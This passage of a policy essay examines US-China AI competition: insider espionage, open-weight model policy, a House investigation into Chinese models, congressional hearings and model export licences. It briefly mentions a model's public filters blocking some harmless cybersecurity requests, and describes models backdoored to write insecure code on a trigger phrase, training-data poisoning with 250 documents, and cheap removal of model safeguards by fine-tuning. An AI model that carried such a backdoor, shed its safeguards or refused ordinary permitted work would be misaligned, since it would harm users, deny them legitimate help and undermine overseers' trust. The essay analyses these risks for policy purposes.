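It would also miss other insiders. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that they told the court the engineer had ties to Saudi Arabia. An American with debts or a grudge could also sell secrets.

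Controls on what employees can do avoid much of this. A laboratory can limit who may reach the weights, require a second person to approve sensitive actions and investigate unusual transfers, regardless of an employee's nationality. Closer monitoring of uploads to personal accounts might have exposed Ding long before he resigned. Such controls work less well against someone who remembers a training method, so there is a good case for vetting the few people who know the most valuable methods.

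Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting among the measures for their highest levels. If a rule required a US security clearance for frontier research, it could exclude most foreign researchers without mentioning nationality, because clearances generally go only to citizens.

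## Openly published models and the reversal of the worry

When a developer such as Meta publishes a model's weights, a Chinese army laboratory can download them the same day, without espionage. Meta can write a licence that forbids military use, but it can't enforce that licence inside the laboratory. For that reason, American open-weight models seemed to help China in 2023 and 2024. Since January 2025, Washington has worried more and more about the opposite problem, that Americans are coming to rely on models Chinese companies publish.

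### The debate over Llama

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department until July 2024 to study the benefits and risks of open models. In May 2024, before the study was finished, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act. It would have given the department clearer authority over exports of AI models, including those that anyone can download. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but Congress never passed it.

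The Commerce Department published its report on 30 July and advised against restrictions for the time being. "We recognize the importance of open systems," Alan Davidson, an assistant secretary of commerce, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2024). The report proposed that the government collect evidence about the risks and keep the option of acting on it later.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small dataset for the field. Reuters could not confirm how well ChatBIT worked. Meta said the researchers had broken its licence, and that one outdated model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in AI.

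Meta had an obvious interest in playing the story down, but it was right that the model was old. Alibaba had published stronger models by then. ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence won't stop an army from using a model, but it does little to show that Llama gave the Chinese army anything it could not have found in China.

### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which it said rivalled the best closed systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes (2026), who argues against restrictions on open models in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that DeepSeek did this despite severe American limits on its chip supply. Those limits may have encouraged openness. According to DW, Chinese companies that could not get the best chips focused on open models built with "good enough" technology.

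Before DeepSeek's R1, officials could assume that the strongest open models were American, so withholding them would deny China capabilities it lacked. But an American release helps China only if it is better, in some useful way, than what Chinese developers already have. If Meta withholds a model no better than DeepSeek's latest, the Chinese army loses nothing, but a start-up in Nairobi that wanted Meta's model will download DeepSeek's instead, build its product around it and perhaps stay with DeepSeek for years.

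This reasoning doesn't extend to the best American models. If Anthropic published the weights of its strongest Claude model, Chinese developers would gain a better model than any of their own. Someone can therefore consistently want more American open models and oppose the release of the most capable ones.

### Washington starts promoting open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted the new view. It said open models had geostrategic value because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. The plan left decisions about publishing models to developers and proposed helping American start-ups and academics get computing power. It also asked the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

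A year later, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government for computing power and shared datasets, and warned against "premature restrictions". Many signatories would profit from the policy they asked for. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, cloud companies rent them out, and DoorDash uses Kimi. But OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed, also signed, while Anthropic did not.

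Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that developing more open models at home was key to countering China, as Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reported. By then the House had a bill on the subject, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* dates its introduction to 27 August, and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it five days later. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), Commerce would have to:

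- identify what keeps people from adopting American open models, and work with companies to remove those barriers;
- assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including risks to personal data, censorship and help with weapons;
- publish comparisons of the two groups' cost, performance and adoption.

The bill would support models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available. It is unclear whether Cursor's Composer 2, an American model built on Moonshot's Kimi, would qualify. The bill is also far from becoming law. It had passed only a subcommittee by 17 September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the bill showed "a deep-seated anxiety" about China's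 success with open models.

### The House investigation of November 2026

In April 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Their announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025.

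These shares depend heavily on what the estimators count. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, the three most used models in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). But that ranking leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

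Over seven months the committees questioned three companies and reviewed their documents, including internal evaluations of the models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. The third company was Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted frontier developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. They published their report on 20 November, with five findings:

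1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to trace.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model competes at that price and quality.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
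4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, with state money behind it, and its developers have begun to cash in.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave and how secure they are.

The finding about price and quality is the best supported, since the companies themselves give the same reasons. Airbnb had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap". The three cases are weaker evidence of how widespread the practice is, because all three companies' use of Chinese models was already public. Airbnb also told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that American providers run the few Chinese models it uses.

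As evidence of a deliberate strategy, the House Homeland Security Committee report cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The instruction is fairly direct evidence of what the government wants, and the researchers' description supports the committees' reading of it. Moonshot and Alibaba may still publish weights for commercial reasons, such as winning customers who would never send their data to a server in China.

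The committees made 12 recommendations, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They made the appeal hours after Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

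### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The chairmen open their report by comparing Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment American phone networks bought for years. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the two companies in 2012. Small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

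The commercial side of the comparison is sound. Companies are again choosing a cheap Chinese product that meets their needs, and no single buyer has much reason to consider the effect of everyone doing the same. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities would "ignore security and safety issues" to lower their initial costs.

The technical side of the comparison with Huawei is weaker. A network operator depends on its supplier for software updates, repairs and spare parts, and the supplier may be able to access equipment it has already sold. Alibaba has no such connection to a copy of Qwen running in a Virginia data centre, so it can't read the prompts, change the weights or switch the model off. The comparison is much closer when an American company uses a model on Alibaba's own servers, because its customers' data goes to Alibaba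 and Alibaba can end the service.

Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears in its instructions. Nobody can find such behavior by reading billions of weights, and testers who never try the phrase would miss it. Running the model on American servers keeps the data in the country but doesn't prevent the model from writing insecure code. The danger is greatest for programming tools and for agents that can act on a company's systems, and much smaller for software that sorts customer complaints.

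Dependence also works differently with open models, because Beijing can withhold the next version but can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Airbnb could then keep its current Qwen model or switch to another. For a simple chatbot, switching may take little more than new settings and a round of testing. A company that has retrained the model on its own data has more to redo, and the chairmen say replacement can take months.

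Models are harder to trace than Huawei radios, which an inspector can find on a tower. Programmers can copy a model, retrain it, rename it and put it inside another product without mentioning where it came from. The bill of materials is a sensible answer, but it relies on every supplier in the chain to report honestly.

The report also combines the danger of American companies using Chinese models with the danger of attackers using them, though the two need different remedies. The chairmen describe attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars in computing. Keeping Qwen out of Airbnb's customer service would not have protected the Korean banks. Defenders have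 to assume that attackers have these models, whether or not American companies use them.

### Proposals to limit Chinese models

According to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, Chan told CNBC that Washington can't really ban Chinese open models because anyone can get the weights online. Chan is right about the files, since people could still get Kimi K3 from a foreign site or a colleague's hard drive if the government made American websites delete it.

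But a ban on commercial use could work even if the file remained available. Airbnb would risk legal and regulatory trouble if it ignored the ban, and the big cloud companies would probably stop offering the models soon after a law took effect. Hobbyists and criminals would mostly carry on as before. A ban could therefore reduce the dependence that worries the chairmen while barely affecting hacking.

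Chan also warned that a ban could raise First Amendment questions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether the amendment protects model weights, since people can't read ideas in them as they can in source code. A law against publishing or sharing weights would face the most serious challenge. The government has far more freedom to decide what its own agencies and contractors may use.

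The administration has considered several weaker measures:

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Americans would need a licence to export to the listed developer | Downloading a published file sends the developer nothing |
| Hosting rule | American hosts would guarantee a Chinese model's security and pay for breaches | Companies running private copies might escape it |
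| Disclosure | Companies would say on their websites that they use Chinese models | It says nothing about whether a particular use is risky |
| Procurement bar | Agencies and contractors could not use the models | It leaves most private use alone |

In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Zhipu's case suggests otherwise, since it is already on the list and anyone can download its models. A listing might still deter cloud companies that need to exchange technical information with the developer.

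The hosting rule began as a possible executive order in 2025, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It could strongly discourage hosting without banning it, because no host can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, and few would accept unlimited liability for them. Reuters reported the disclosure plan in November 2026 but could not tell whether it was gaining support. Disclosure would embarrass consumer brands more than little-known companies. The plan would also need a rule for altered models, such as the Qwen model that Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure.

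Officials who preferred light regulation blocked Commerce's draft rules in 2025. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 and White House staff changes then helped supporters of tighter limits regain influence. One source close to the government described the result, built from procurement rules and the threat of sanctions, as "slower and more durable" than a ban. But the government has not always followed its own advice. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

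### Does restricting open models harm safety?

Supporters of open models often go beyond economics and argue that restrictions would make people less safe. Gomes and the signatories of Microsoft's letter make the fullest versions of this argument, which rests on several claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

Gomes argues that restrictions leave demand in place but push it out of sight. Much of the world lacks the computing power to train its own models; only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the specialised chips AI needs. If people can't get open models openly, Gomes argues, they will turn to unofficial copies, foreign servers or smuggled chips, where nobody can watch for misuse. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is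 good evidence that people evade workplace rules, but not that they do more harm afterwards. Some would-be attackers will also give up when a tool becomes hard to find.

Closed models can also be vulnerable to retraining, which some argue is the real weakness that restrictions on weights miss. Researchers have removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20, using the retraining service OpenAI sells to customers. But OpenAI can watch for such retraining and stop it, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. The difference between open and closed models is therefore smaller than people often assume, but still important.

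Microsoft and the other signatories add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that, as with open-source software, many independent researchers will find flaws a single company misses. Defenders do need such tools, especially organisations that can't get into a programme like Project Glasswing. The comparison with software is less convincing, because researchers can test weights but can't read them line by line, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies that attackers already have. A developer can also give defenders hosted access without publishing the weights, although defenders then depend on its permission and may run into refusals meant for criminals.

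The last claim is that American restraint protects nobody because Chinese developers will publish comparable models anyway. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it applies only to abilities that Chinese open models already have. Waiting to publish a model well ahead of them still gives defenders time to make repairs. The range of abilities the claim covers grows with every Chinese release. In April 2026, publishing a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills would have given attackers new abilities, but by the end of September GLM-5.3 had already given them much of the same capability.

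## How the concern was presented in hearings and public debate

In May 2025, two congressional committees held hearings on AI and competition with China. At the House Judiciary hearing on 7 May, members and witnesses talked mainly about theft. At the Senate Commerce hearing on 8 May, four technology executives gave opening statements about electricity, skills, chips and exports, and none of them mentioned theft. One of the four was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had accused DeepSeek months earlier of misusing the outputs of OpenAI's models.

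Members of Congress and their witnesses have described the problem in four main ways:

| Description | The claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A race to be won | The United States and China are competing for the same lead | Both countries want the same thing, and the winner keeps a lasting advantage |
| Property being stolen | Chinese organisations take models, methods or answers that belong to American companies | The companies own these things, and taking them explains much of China's progress |
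| A weapon that must not spread | The most capable models are dangerous in hostile hands | Someone can keep them out of those hands |
| A dependence to be avoided | Americans and their allies are coming to rely on AI that Beijing controls | Switching later is costly, and Beijing can exploit that |

Most speakers combine two or three of these, but they lead to different policies.

### A race to be won

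Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, told the Senate Commerce hearing that America "has to beat China" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, said she was "all for winning" too, but they agreed much less about what the winner would get.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 18% in China, which leaves 78% to compete for. On this view, American companies should sell AI to as many countries as they safely can.

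Alperovitch (2026), chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the Select Committee in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* that he expects AI systems to start speeding up their own improvement at some point. The first country to reach that point could gain a permanent lead. In that case, computing power matters more than customers, and selling chips widely is risky if Chinese companies can rent them abroad.

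Some members saw the stakes as political. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said "we need to understand what we're racing for", and named American values. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, Carson drew a similar lesson from the Select Committee's June 2025 hearing on why American AI must lead, saying that a win for Chinese models would bring a future of censorship and surveillance.

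In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) doubted that the United States and China were in the same AI race. Chan wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and building human-level AI mattered. But Chan said China was running several races, including ones to make models more efficient and to put AI into robots and vehicles. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

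People who describe AI competition as a race usually want faster development. Senator Tim Sheehy asked each executive to say in five words or less what they needed from the government to win. Smith wanted more electricians and broader AI education. The others asked for help with large building projects, policies that would let them move faster, and attention to supply chains. None of these measures would stop a Chinese laboratory from copying an American model, and faster American development might give rivals a better model to copy.

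### Property being stolen

The House hearing the day before had focused on copying. Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired it, said China had invested at most a third as much in AI as the United States and had already caught up. He attributed part of China's speed to theft, reverse engineering and evasion of export controls (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, hearing transcript, 2025).

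Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, called DeepSeek's progress "straight-up stealing". Helen Toner asked to respond and said DeepSeek's researchers had been "genuinely innovating". She said their use of OpenAI's outputs appeared to be a small part of the work and a common practice among American developers.

They also disagreed about export controls on chips. Jensen said the controls had been futile, while Toner called them "a huge success", or at least thought they showed signs of becoming one. She said DeepSeek bought the chips for its famous model in 2023, after the first controls but before the government extended them to those chips. If so, the model is poor evidence that the later controls failed, though it doesn't show that they succeeded either.

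People who see the problem as theft want courts and police to deal with it. Jensen proposed updating intellectual property law and declassifying intelligence so that lawyers could use it against Chinese companies. He also suggested sabotaging the worst offenders' computers, which goes well beyond an owner's normal remedies for theft.

Issa used the same description to argue against disclosure rules for American developers, because anything they disclosed might reach China. John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the example of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which would have made some companies tell the government how they protected their model weights. He said hackers would break into the government's database and use it as a target list.

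That is a good reason to be careful about where the government keeps such information, but a weak reason for companies to disclose nothing. Toner suggested letting independent auditors work inside a company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. She also pointed out that the public mostly needs to know about a model's abilities and risks, which a company can describe without revealing how it built the model.

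Treating AI as property also leaves out its owners' obligations to other people. Jamie Raskin, the full committee's senior Democrat, said AI companies had responsibilities to other rights holders and to consumers. The property view overlooks some harms to third parties as well, since a Chinese hacker who pays for an account with a legitimate card may do great harm to others without stealing anything from the developer.

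### A weapon that must not spread

At a House Homeland Security hearing in December 2025, Logan Graham of Anthropic testified about the GTG-1002 campaign, in which hackers used Claude through ordinary accounts. The most direct remedy was therefore for Anthropic to watch its customers more closely.

Others who discuss AI in terms of weapons want to control the supply of chips. Alperovitch compared selling advanced chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race, and wanted the government to refuse all licences for such sales. He mocked the idea that America should have sold the Soviets rockets to get them "addicted" to its technology, which is much like the argument that defenders of chip sales make about China today.

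Unlike most rockets, AI chips often go to civilian buyers such as hospitals and car makers. Alperovitch had already addressed this objection, arguing that Chinese law can compel any company to help the army or intelligence services, so chips sold to a civilian company may not stay in civilian use. The comparison with rockets works reasonably well for chips, because few factories can make the best ones and officials can count them, but it works badly for model weights, which a thief can copy while the owner still has them.

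Carson asked at the April 2026 hearing whether China would be as careful as Anthropic if it built a model like Mythos. Alperovitch answered that China already makes its researchers report software flaws to the government before publishing them. That rule is a good reason to expect Chinese officials to exploit flaws that an AI model finds. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies will do with their models, and Zhipu initially withheld GLM-5.3's weights later that year.

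Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, went further and said China had "no guardrails" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). Toner had told the House a year earlier that people who argue this way tend to overlook the "pretty hefty regulations" China imposes on its AI industry.

### A dependence to be avoided

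Cantwell warned the Senate hearing that if America moved too slowly, the world might end up with "another Huawei". Smith drew the same lesson from Huawei's success with 5G phone networks. Both wanted American companies to reach foreign customers first.

By 2026 the concern included American companies' growing use of Chinese models, and in July Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to the commerce secretary about it. IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Cotton wanted to bar government contractors from using more of these models and to support open American alternatives. He was especially worried that defence contractors wrote software with Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Moonshot's Kimi.

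Cotton also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. IANS does not name the report the estimate came from or explain how the figure was calculated, so it is weaker evidence than the Cursor example. The fullest case for this description came later, in the joint House report of November 2026.

People who warn about dependence rarely oppose all forms of it. Cotton, for example, wanted customers abroad to build on American models so that the United States could set "standards, norms, and dependencies". American officials should not be surprised if other governments, including friendly ones, worry about relying on the United States for the same reasons.

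China's dependence on American technology also makes export controls possible. Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, said that China relied on the United States and its allies for chipmaking machines, chips and models. But he also worried that China's heavy purchases of those machines could one day leave Americans dependent on Chinese chips. Alperovitch similarly feared that if China came to dominate the market for older, simpler chips, as it hopes to, it could threaten to cut off supplies in response to American controls.

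### What the witnesses disagreed about in April 2026

The Select Committee titled its hearing of 16 April 2026 "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", presenting the issue as both theft and a race. Moolenaar spent most of his opening statement on chips and chipmaking machines, and discussed models last. He described alleged smugglers using a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels from servers and putting the labels on fakes to fool inspectors.

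The Coalition for a Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* complained that the committee's leaders cared about stolen models while the witnesses discussed "more obvious problems". The advocacy group exaggerated the difference, because Moolenaar talked about chips at least as much as the witnesses did.

Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the three witnesses whether distillation was the most important way for China to get advanced AI illicitly. Chan called it a major issue but said access to computing power was "up there" with it. Mahmood pointed to model weights, which he said American companies could not protect if Beijing decided to steal them. Alperovitch named both distillation and American chips, and said leading AI researchers had consistently given him those two reasons for China's rapid progress.

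Their priorities followed from these answers. Alperovitch wanted to stop chip sales. Mahmood wanted security standards for laboratories and more government experts on AI. Chan supported some export controls but thought most of the effort should go into building AI at home.

Mahmood's list of threats was the longest. Besides distillation, hacking and dishonest employees, it included sabotage of American models by "poisoning" their training data, which means planting text that trains a model to behave badly in a hidden way. In a study Mahmood cited, researchers did this with 250 documents, and larger models did not require more. Mahmood concluded that Chinese agents could do the same to today's best models. That is a large extrapolation, because the models he described had 13 billion weights and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many.

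Mahmood also argued that Chinese models' steady lag of a few months was a sign of copying, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Distillation could produce a steady lag, but so could reading American papers, hiring people who had worked at American companies or buying similar chips a little later. The lag also isn't very steady, since AISI's estimates for hacking alone have ranged from four to ten months.

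Six days later, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Stealth Stealing". Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, warned against focusing on distillation at the expense of other dangers. A company has limited staff to look for misuse, and time used to look for distillation can't be used to look for Chinese cyberattacks. Toner also mentioned a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about how the company builds its technology, but did not attribute the attack to China.

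Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that a witness put the cost of Chinese intellectual property theft at $400 billion to $600 billion a year. That estimate covers the whole American economy, so it provides little information about AI. The White House published its accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation the day after the testimony, which Legis1 took as a sign of coordination. The two may have been coordinated, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

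### Where the parties agree and differ

Republicans and Democrats agree that China should not get American AI by fraud or smuggling. In the week after the Select Committee's hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of export control bills with bipartisan support, including one against distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. Cruz and Cantwell had both opposed Biden's limits on chip sales to most other countries.

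Chip sales to China divide Congress from the White House more than they divide the parties. The Trump administration made some of these sales easier in January 2026. Moolenaar praised the administration's smuggling prosecutions, but a report from his House Select Committee on China, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), recommended a bill that would replace the administration's process for reviewing chip exports. Cotton, another Republican, asked the administration for strict controls. Democrats are freer to criticise the president by name. Cantwell said a president should not use export controls to bargain in trade talks.

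The parties differ more over researchers born in China. On the same day in April, Mahmood and Carson both cited the figure that 38% of top AI researchers in America were born there. Mahmood said it measured how exposed American laboratories are to Chinese spies. Carson said it showed that the country needed immigrants, and attacked the administration's $100,000 fee for the visas that many AI researchers use.

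In May 2025, Issa asked Toner whether Beijing could pressure researchers through relatives in China. Toner agreed that this was a concern for a small fraction of them, and Issa replied that one would be enough. But he also thought that people who could not count on staying in America had less reason to be loyal, and he suggested visa reform to keep the best of them. Jensen, who was as alarmed about theft as anyone on the panel, said that his own laboratory would lose two of its four people if it lost its visa holders.

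Toner told the Senate in 2026 that companies needed "a scalpel", not "a sledgehammer" of measures against immigrants. She wanted companies to have clearer legal permission to vet and monitor people with access to important secrets, which would address much of Issa's concern.

Democrats asked for more corporate accountability. Hank Johnson wanted minimum cybersecurity standards and called the choice between innovation and responsibility a false one. Khanna asked for rules to protect consumers and jobs. Cruz said "standards" was often a code word for regulation, and Issa opposed making companies disclose their secrets.

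Witnesses close to the Trump administration were more willing than Cruz to regulate AI companies if the purpose was to keep China out. Mahmood wanted Congress to let the Defense Department set security standards for every large AI developer and to protect employees who report security failures. Nick Andersen, an official in Trump's first term, complained to the House that companies building the next generation of models faced no minimum security requirements. He called himself "antiregulation" but compared such requirements to the body armour he wore in Iraq, which he said he had never considered a burdensome rule.

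In April, Khanna tried to use this common ground by asking the witnesses whether they would strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI institute, on safety and security regulation. Mahmood and Chan both supported a stronger institute. Mahmood suggested funding it at $50 million to $100 million a year, compared with the $30 million in total it had received since 2023. But CAISI tests models and develops standards, so more money would not by itself impose any duty on a company.

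### Who gains from each description

All four executives at the May 2025 Senate hearing described a race with China, and each asked for something that would help their own company:

| Company | What it sells | What its executive asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hosted models | More power and data centres, training-data rules no stricter than rivals face, no government approval before release |
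| AMD | AI chips | Simple export rules and wide adoption of American technology |
| CoreWeave | Rented computing power | Faster permits, stable rules and access to foreign markets |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | An end to caps on chip exports to about 120 countries |

Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) summed up the requests as minimal regulation and maximum government support. Altman said that America needed to win with its products as well as its chips and models, and acknowledged his own interest by adding that he was "talking my book a little bit".

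Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with Chinese ones, so it benefits when officials see distillation as theft and powerful models as weapons. Chip and cloud companies benefit more when officials worry that foreign customers will buy Chinese technology instead of American technology.

Members of Congress also have interests. Greg Stanton, whose Arizona district includes chipmakers, told the April hearing that the contest to make more powerful chips would decide the AI race. Shontel Brown, from Cleveland, said the competition with China was ultimately about union jobs.

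Critics think these incentives inflate the threat. Yann LeCun made this argument when Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 campaign. Statements at the hearings partly support a calmer view. Moolenaar himself said that, adjusted for quality, Huawei's planned output of 750,000 of its newest chips equaled less than a week of American production. Toner told the House that China's AI industry was competitive but not about to overtake America's and run far ahead.

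But a witness who stands to gain from a policy can still be right about it. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for a federal agency to license and audit powerful models (Fortune, 2025). Two years later he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Critics can explain both positions by self-interest, since licences would keep out small competitors and having no licences would save OpenAI trouble, but Congress can't tell from his motives which position was better.

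A claim is more credible when someone without the same interest can check it. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 meets this standard fairly well, because CAISI also found the model unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's estimate of how far ahead America would be without distillation lacks such a check. Witnesses are also more credible when they support a policy that could cost them money. Smith wanted to sell more computing power abroad, but he also supported controls to stop Chinese users from accessing the chips for improper purposes.

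Witnesses' interests probably affect what they leave out more than whether their statements are true. A company has little reason to volunteer that its security is poor or that its employees are afraid to report problems. No AI company testified at the Select Committee's April hearing, where Mahmood raised both subjects. Think tanks have donors and political allies too, but those interests don't always match the companies'.

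## Export licences for AI models, from the 2025 rule to the 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department has twice required export licences for AI models rather than for chips. In January 2025 it published a rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule gave companies four months to prepare and did not cover ordinary chatbot users. In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter that took effect immediately and covered every foreign user of two models, including people who only typed questions into them.

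### The 2025 rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added the weights of some closed models to the export control list. A developer would need a licence to send those weights to any country. The entry covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many.

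BIS used computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. A developer can count the operations before anyone has tested the model, but the measure goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods keep halving the computing needed about every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about an eighth of the computing and would need no licence for the result.

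BIS concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish a model's architecture and code, or rivals can work them out, but training new weights takes a huge cluster of chips. BIS thought storing weights abroad raised the risk of theft, even when a trustworthy company held them in an allied country. But it also wanted to let American developers keep copies abroad so they could serve foreign customers well.

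The 2025 rule required a licence for every destination, with exceptions, because a rule covering China alone would have been easy to avoid. Chinese companies had already bought restricted chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. The main exception favoured 18 places besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there, and without a parent company elsewhere, could use the exception for both chips and weights if they met its conditions. India, Israel, Poland and Singapore were not on the list.

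Published weights needed no licence, which was BIS's usual practice for published software. A developer might therefore need permission to send its weights to one customer in Warsaw, but not to release them to everyone, including the Chinese army. Few companies would give away such an expensive model just to avoid applying for a licence.

BIS also wrote that the rule placed "no new restrictions" on apps and programming interfaces, through which people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models.

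### What survived the rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The announcement left the entry for weights in the regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the policy that followed as non-enforcement, which meant that developers did not have to comply with the entry.

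Commerce also kept the broader powers it had before the rule. The Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS regulations let the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries.

Few people expected Commerce to use these powers on a chatbot. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes, but ten days later Anthropic needed an export licence.

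### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners.

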